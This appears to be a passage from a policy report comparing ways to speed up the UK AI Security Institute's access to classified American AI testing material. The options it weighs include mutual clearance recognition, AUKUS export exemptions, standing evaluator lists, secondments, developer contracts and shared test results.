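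A British agency could thus vouch publicly for an American conclusion without revealing the evidence. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment. This agreement is more reassuring if the NCSC's own mathematicians had seen and checked the work, because two governments would then have reached the same judgement. If the NCSC had seen only a summary, it was mostly repeating the American view. Whitehouse's reported remarks don't show which of these happened or whether UK AISI was included in the briefing.

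Withholding the evidence was practical because most people could act without it. The main advice was to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption that doesn't share the weaknesses. A network operator can do that without knowing which older algorithm is affected. The American agencies also wrote separately for different readers. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies published a general statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA issued separate guidance the same day for operators of the most sensitive government networks. The NCSC responded that day with advice for British organisations. An engineer repairing a misuse filter couldn't work from a statement as vague as the American agencies' general one, because he needs to know what got past the filter.

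The vagueness also caused confusion. Two days before the American statement, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the newer encryption, and the NSA left it unclear whether its warning was about that research. Whitehouse had to explain that the two were "not in the same ballpark". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026), Geller reported that experts stressed that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

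In their statement of 5 December, the companies ruled out a connection with Anthropic's earlier research. The American agencies could probably have done so three days earlier without helping an attacker, since they were already urging everyone to adopt the newer encryption. Anyone writing a releasable summary should consider what readers are most likely to confuse the finding with, and get the originator's permission to rule that out.

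Without the evidence, it is also hard to judge how fast to move. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems, though Whitehouse insisted that it wasn't optional. The systems differ, so these dates may all be sensible, but a British bank can't check for itself whether 2030 is soon enough.

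## Comparing proposals for faster allied access

An evaluator from UK AISI who asks to read a classified American report may wait about eight weeks, even if the developer plans to release the model in 30 days. The most familiar proposal for shortening the wait, recognising clearances across the Five Eyes countries, can save no more than the time spent on vetting and its paperwork. In the worked case of a visit to a Defense Department site, the British checks took only five of the 37 working days. Recognition should therefore be compared with proposals that address the other delays.

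There are at least four proposals for faster allied access. Governments could keep a standing list of evaluators whom both sides have approved in advance. They could second evaluators to each other's institutes for months at a time. Developers could show evaluators company-confidential material under contract, without requiring a clearance. Or each country could run its own tests and share the results.

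Named advocates support recognition of clearances, but for defence work rather than AI testing. The British and American institutes endorsed staff transfers in their 2024 partnership, and the 2025 safeguard tests were already done under agreements with the developers. The standing list and the detailed designs below for secondments, contracts and shared results were devised for this comparison, though others may have proposed something similar.

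| Option | Speed (rough estimate) | Legal change | Main security risk | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Years to negotiate, then days or weeks per person | A new agreement and perhaps new laws | One country's vetting mistake reaches the others | A second round of vetting |
| Standing list | Months to set up, then days per model | Probably none, though some people may need export licences | Spies learn whom to target | Late security checks and visit requests |
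| Long secondment | One to three months to arrange | Probably none at a civilian institute | Long exposure to the host's secrets | Repeated visit requests |
| Contract without a clearance | Days, if the developer is willing | None | A leak of the model or its safeguards | Clearances and government disclosure decisions |
| Separate tests, shared results | Days for unclassified results, longer for classified ones | None | A leak of the findings | The need to use the other country's model |

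A contract is the best choice for most tests, with a standing list for the classified part. Recognition ranks lower because it is slow to negotiate and removes an obstacle that rarely causes the longest delay. None of the five proposals would let UK AISI overrule a developer or a White House that refused access.

### Recognition between American agencies

The United States is a good test of the idea because its agencies answer to one president and have had decades to practise. *Reciprocity Policy*, an archived list from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes a 1995 presidential order, a 2004 law, three memorandums from the White House budget office between 2005 and 2007, and more rules from 2008. Another directive followed in 2018. The government probably would not have needed so many if agencies had complied with the first.

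The 2004 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires every agency to accept the clearance investigations and decisions of any authorised agency. An agency may not investigate someone who already has a current clearance at the same level. It may still require a polygraph, and the official in charge of clearance policy can refuse recognition of an individual clearance on national security grounds. The law applies only within the US executive branch.

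The 2018 directive, *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications*, usually called SEAD 7, was issued by the director of national intelligence as Security Executive Agent. It gives agencies five business days to decide whether to accept a clearance and lists seven exceptions. For example, an agency may refuse if the last investigation is more than seven years old, the clearance is interim or suspended, or new information casts doubt on the person.

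The five-day limit excludes the time needed for a polygraph, extra checks, an assessment of whether the person suits the job, and obtaining the investigation file, which the agency holding it must supply within ten business days. An agency can therefore meet the deadline while the person waits for months.

SEAD 7 has looser rules for visitors. For a visit or an exchange of information, an agency must accept an active clearance no matter how old the investigation is, and can't ask for updated security information. But this rule excludes secondments and task forces. If the Five Eyes copied it, recognition would be easiest for short visits, although a security assurance already serves nearly the same purpose for them. Recognition would be hardest for secondments, where it could save much more time.

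Transfers have become much faster, at least within the Defense Department. They took 65 days on average when DCSA, the main investigating agency, began studying the problem in January 2020, ClearanceJobs reported. From April to June 2026, they took up to two days within the department, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Even 65 days is far less than the 243 that contractors now wait on average for a new Top Secret clearance. The council plans to extend its measure to the rest of the government once it has better data.

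Older evidence from contractors is less encouraging. INSA's *Security Clearance Reciprocity* (2019), from an industry association, describes a firm with more than 700 employees waiting for transfers. Its staff waited an average of 94 days for a new agency to accept their clearances. Polygraphs added 12 to 18 months for some people who already held top-level clearances. Some agencies ordered paper copies of old investigations by post, which could take months. Contractors lose money while their staff wait, so the association had reason to stress the bad cases.

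Distrust is part of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists cites a 2004 Pentagon study that blamed "turf and trust". GAO surveyed 31 agencies for *Federal Workforce* (2024), and 17 said that distrust of another agency's vetting affected their decisions, 12 of them only rarely. One agency objected that some others give people access to compartmented intelligence without a clean polygraph result. Officials who oversee the system told GAO that some agencies repeat investigations or reviews despite SEAD 7.

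Bad records were a more common complaint in GAO's survey. Of the 31 agencies, 28 had come across incomplete records, and 22 called incomplete or inaccurate records their biggest difficulty. More than half of the contractors who replied were still satisfied with the process. GAO didn't design its samples to represent the whole government. It evidently still sees a problem, though, because in July its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) again urged better computer systems for these decisions.

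The American experience suggests that requiring agencies to recognise each other's clearances can save months, if they trust each other's vetting and can see each other's records. A British evaluator with Developed Vetting (DV) would start at a disadvantage on both counts, because she probably hasn't taken a polygraph and American officials presumably can't search the British system that holds her file.

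### What AUKUS has changed

AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, the UK and the US, has made some progress towards recognition across borders. Since September 2024, American arms-export rules have exempted many transfers among the three countries from licensing. The exemption (section 126.7, eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*) covers defence equipment, technical data and services, except for a list of excluded technologies. Recipients can be national government departments or organisations that the State Department has approved as "Authorized Users".

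By December 2025 more than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined that list, according to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department confirmed that the exemption covers classified transfers, though other American rules on protecting secrets still apply.

UK AISI is part of central government, so it could probably receive items under the exemption without joining the list. But the exemption wouldn't normally cover commercial models, such as those in the June 2026 ban. The exemption would matter more if the Pentagon adapted a model for a weapons system and wanted British testers to examine it.

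Section 126.18 of the eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, lets British and Australian citizens who also hold another nationality receive classified defence articles without a further licence if Australia, the UK or the US has granted them a clearance equivalent to US Secret or above. They must also work for an eligible organisation and, unless they are on military duty, be in one of those three countries.

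Suppose a tester at UK AISI has British and Indian citizenship and a Security Check (SC) clearance. If the institute has lawfully received a classified American military model, this rule lets it give her access without another State Department licence. Her British clearance counts under American law as evidence that she can be trusted. But the rule doesn't give her an American clearance or settle which secrets Britain may receive.

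For unclassified defence articles, the same section exempts regular employees from needing a clearance if their only nationalities are those of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, and they meet conditions on location and confidentiality. A Canadian on UK AISI's staff could therefore qualify without SC-level vetting.

Canada and New Zealand get less from AUKUS as countries. Congress left Canada out of the law behind the 126.7 exemption, although Canada has an older exemption of its own. Canada also shares a fast track for licences with Britain and Australia. The limit is 30 days for applications connected to agreements between governments and 45 days for others. Even 30 days, which may be quick for an arms export, could use up all the time before a model's release. The State Department rejected a suggestion for an open licence to pass unclassified items on to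 other allies, including the rest of the Five Eyes.

The export reforms haven't made clearances portable. Sophia Gaston of King's College London told MPs that the lack of mutual recognition of clearances and classifications had "profoundly inhibited" the reforms, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, compared the barriers in the rules to a "fishing knot" that needed both regulatory and legislative fixes, according to Salem's *State Dept* (2026).

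In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) asked the British government to produce, within six months, a plan for either mutual recognition or "continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work. It also suggested that ministers consider an AUKUS visa. Jarvis (2026), answering for the government in June, noted the recommendation and promised a full reply, which the committee published on 9 July in its *1st Special Report* (2026). Even a scheme that fully met the committee's request would cover only AUKUS-related work, so UK AISI would have to argue that testing commercial models counts as such work.

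Continuity of clearance is the more modest reform and may be the more useful. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald told the committee that British experts can lose their clearance while working for an AUKUS partner and have to reapply when they come home. Britain could probably fix this by itself by keeping people's clearances active while they are abroad, which would make it easier for UK AISI to lend someone to CAISI for a year.

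### Would recognition help AI testers?

The best argument for recognition is that very few people can do this work. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires people who understand both biology and AI, and only some of them hold a high clearance. Suppose UK AISI hires an Australian cyber specialist who has held Negative Vetting 2, Australia's TOP SECRET clearance, for years. Britain usually expects ten years' residence for DV, so she might be unable to read TOP SECRET results in London until about 2036. If Britain recognised her Australian clearance, she might start within weeks.

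Short testing periods strengthen this argument, because recognition would give an institute more people who are already cleared when a model arrives. But recognition would mainly help people who take a job with an employer in another country. A British evaluator visiting Washington for a day can already rely on a security assurance, and she is waiting for the visit approval and the disclosure decision.

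One objection to mutual recognition is that the five countries don't vet people equally, since their rules on interviews, polygraphs and citizenship differ. Governments could respond by recognising only matching levels and letting the host add a missing step, such as an interview. American agencies can already require a polygraph when they accept each other's clearances. But if an American host required one from a British evaluator, much of the delay could return.

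Full recognition would also take some control away from governments, since officials in London would in effect decide whom Washington had to trust. If the FBI had doubts about a British evaluator, it would want to block her access at once without having to prove its case to London. The 2004 American law offers a model because it allows refusals in individual cases. Each government could also keep its own decisions on need to know and on which secrets to release. These safeguards answer most of the objection, but with them, recognition would guarantee the evaluator very little.

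The hardest objection to answer is that recognising allies' clearances would let one country's vetting mistake affect the other four. If British vetting missed a spy, he could take a sensitive job in any of the five countries without facing a second investigation that might catch him. If Britain later suspended his clearance, the other four would need to know the same day, but American agencies struggle to keep complete records even for one another. Supporters can fairly reply that allies already share secrets with people they haven't vetted themselves, though that sharing usually covers particular documents or visits, and a recognised clearance could give access to many more.

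The five countries could limit the damage by recognising clearances for one project at a time and requiring immediate notice of any suspension. For AI testing, this arrangement would be much like a standing list.

### A standing list or a long secondment

UK AISI and CAISI might each nominate 15 people to a standing list. Once a year, their governments would exchange security assurances and approve recurring visits. Disclosure officers would agree in advance which kinds of findings the people on the list could read. Developers and the institutes would sign confidentiality agreements covering the same people, and the Commerce Department could issue any export licences likely to be needed.

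The AUKUS list of Authorized Users is an encouraging precedent because it shows that the US will approve foreign recipients before it knows exactly what they will receive. But the list covers organisations, and a list of individual testers would need more upkeep as people changed jobs.

If such a list had existed in the worked case, the evaluator could have skipped the 30-working-day visit request. She would still have needed a room and, if the annex fell outside the agreed categories, a disclosure decision. The institutes would have to keep the names secret, since they would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. They would also need a quick way to add someone, because a new model might raise a problem that none of the 30 people understands.

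Secondment has the different advantage that the secondee is already in the building when the model arrives. The Commerce Department's 30 days' notice for long-term guests matters much less if it ends before there is a model to test. Britain and Canada also plan to explore staff exchanges.

A tester seconded from UK AISI to CAISI may learn things that she can't tell the British government. A classified finding needs the same release decision whether she describes it to colleagues or sends them a document. She would also spend most of her time on CAISI's priorities, and UK AISI would lose a good tester while she was away. Secondments probably do more to build trust and teach each institute how the other works than to deliver a particular report. That could still save time later, because American officials may respond faster to a request from someone they have worked with for six months.

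### Contracts and shared results

Contracts with developers, like the agreements behind the 2025 safeguard tests, are the fastest way to get most of the evidence. A company can grant access whenever it chooses, and nobody has to request a visit or write a tearline.

A stronger contract could guarantee UK AISI a minimum testing period before each release, perhaps 20 working days. It could also list the findings that UK AISI may share with allies, and require the developer to tell UK AISI about any government request to delay access. Under that last term, UK AISI might have learned of the White House's September request from the developers instead of a newspaper. But developers would probably insist on an exception for government orders, and no contract can override export law.

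The obvious risk is a leak, since some testers would have had only basic checks. UK AISI and the developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on the developer's computers, logging what testers do and showing safeguard details only to those who need them. These measures also protect against carelessness and stolen passwords, which vetting does little to prevent.

Separate tests with shared results would be most useful when the US doesn't want British testers to use a model. CAISI would run the tests, and UK AISI would get the scores. To find out whether it can rely on those scores, UK AISI could first propose that both institutes run the same tests on a public model. If UK AISI got a success rate of 62% and CAISI got 61%, UK AISI would have some reason to trust CAISI's score on the unreleased model. If CAISI got 45%, the two should find out why before either relied on the other's scores.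 UK AISI could also supply its own test questions for CAISI to use.

Scores can't replace access, however, because a tester can't refine an attack on a model's safeguards with only a table of results. The US would also decide what to share, and during a dispute like September's it might withhold the results along with the model. It would want something in return, too, so UK AISI would need findings of its own that CAISI lacked.

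### Building British models instead

The American restrictions of June 2026 led some people in Britain to argue that the country should depend less on foreign AI. In July, the Commons science committee warned that British scientists could lose access to AI, space and quantum technologies "at a whim" because the UK lacks its own capabilities (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). It wanted an overarching plan and asked ministers to explain how Britain would rely less on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argues more bluntly that Britain can't rely on its allies, so it should fix its funding for startups and build more of the technology itself.

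If Britain had a strong model of its own, hospitals and companies that used it could keep working through another American ban. UK AISI could test the model without asking the US government, and Parliament could require its developer to cooperate. American agencies would presumably want to examine a powerful foreign model, so the British government could ask for access to an American one in return. More computing power at home would also let UK AISI test open-weight models on a larger scale without anyone's permission.

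But a British model wouldn't give UK AISI the right to see an American one. British businesses would probably keep using American models as long as those were better, and criminals could use them against British networks whatever models the British used. Tests of a British model would reveal little about the flaws in Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards, because each company builds its own. The project might also depend on American chips, which US export rules can restrict as well.

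A competitive British developer would also take years and a great deal of money to build, and in the meantime American companies would release many more models that UK AISI needed to test. Having such a developer might eventually improve Britain's bargaining position, but it wouldn't give UK AISI faster access to the next American model.
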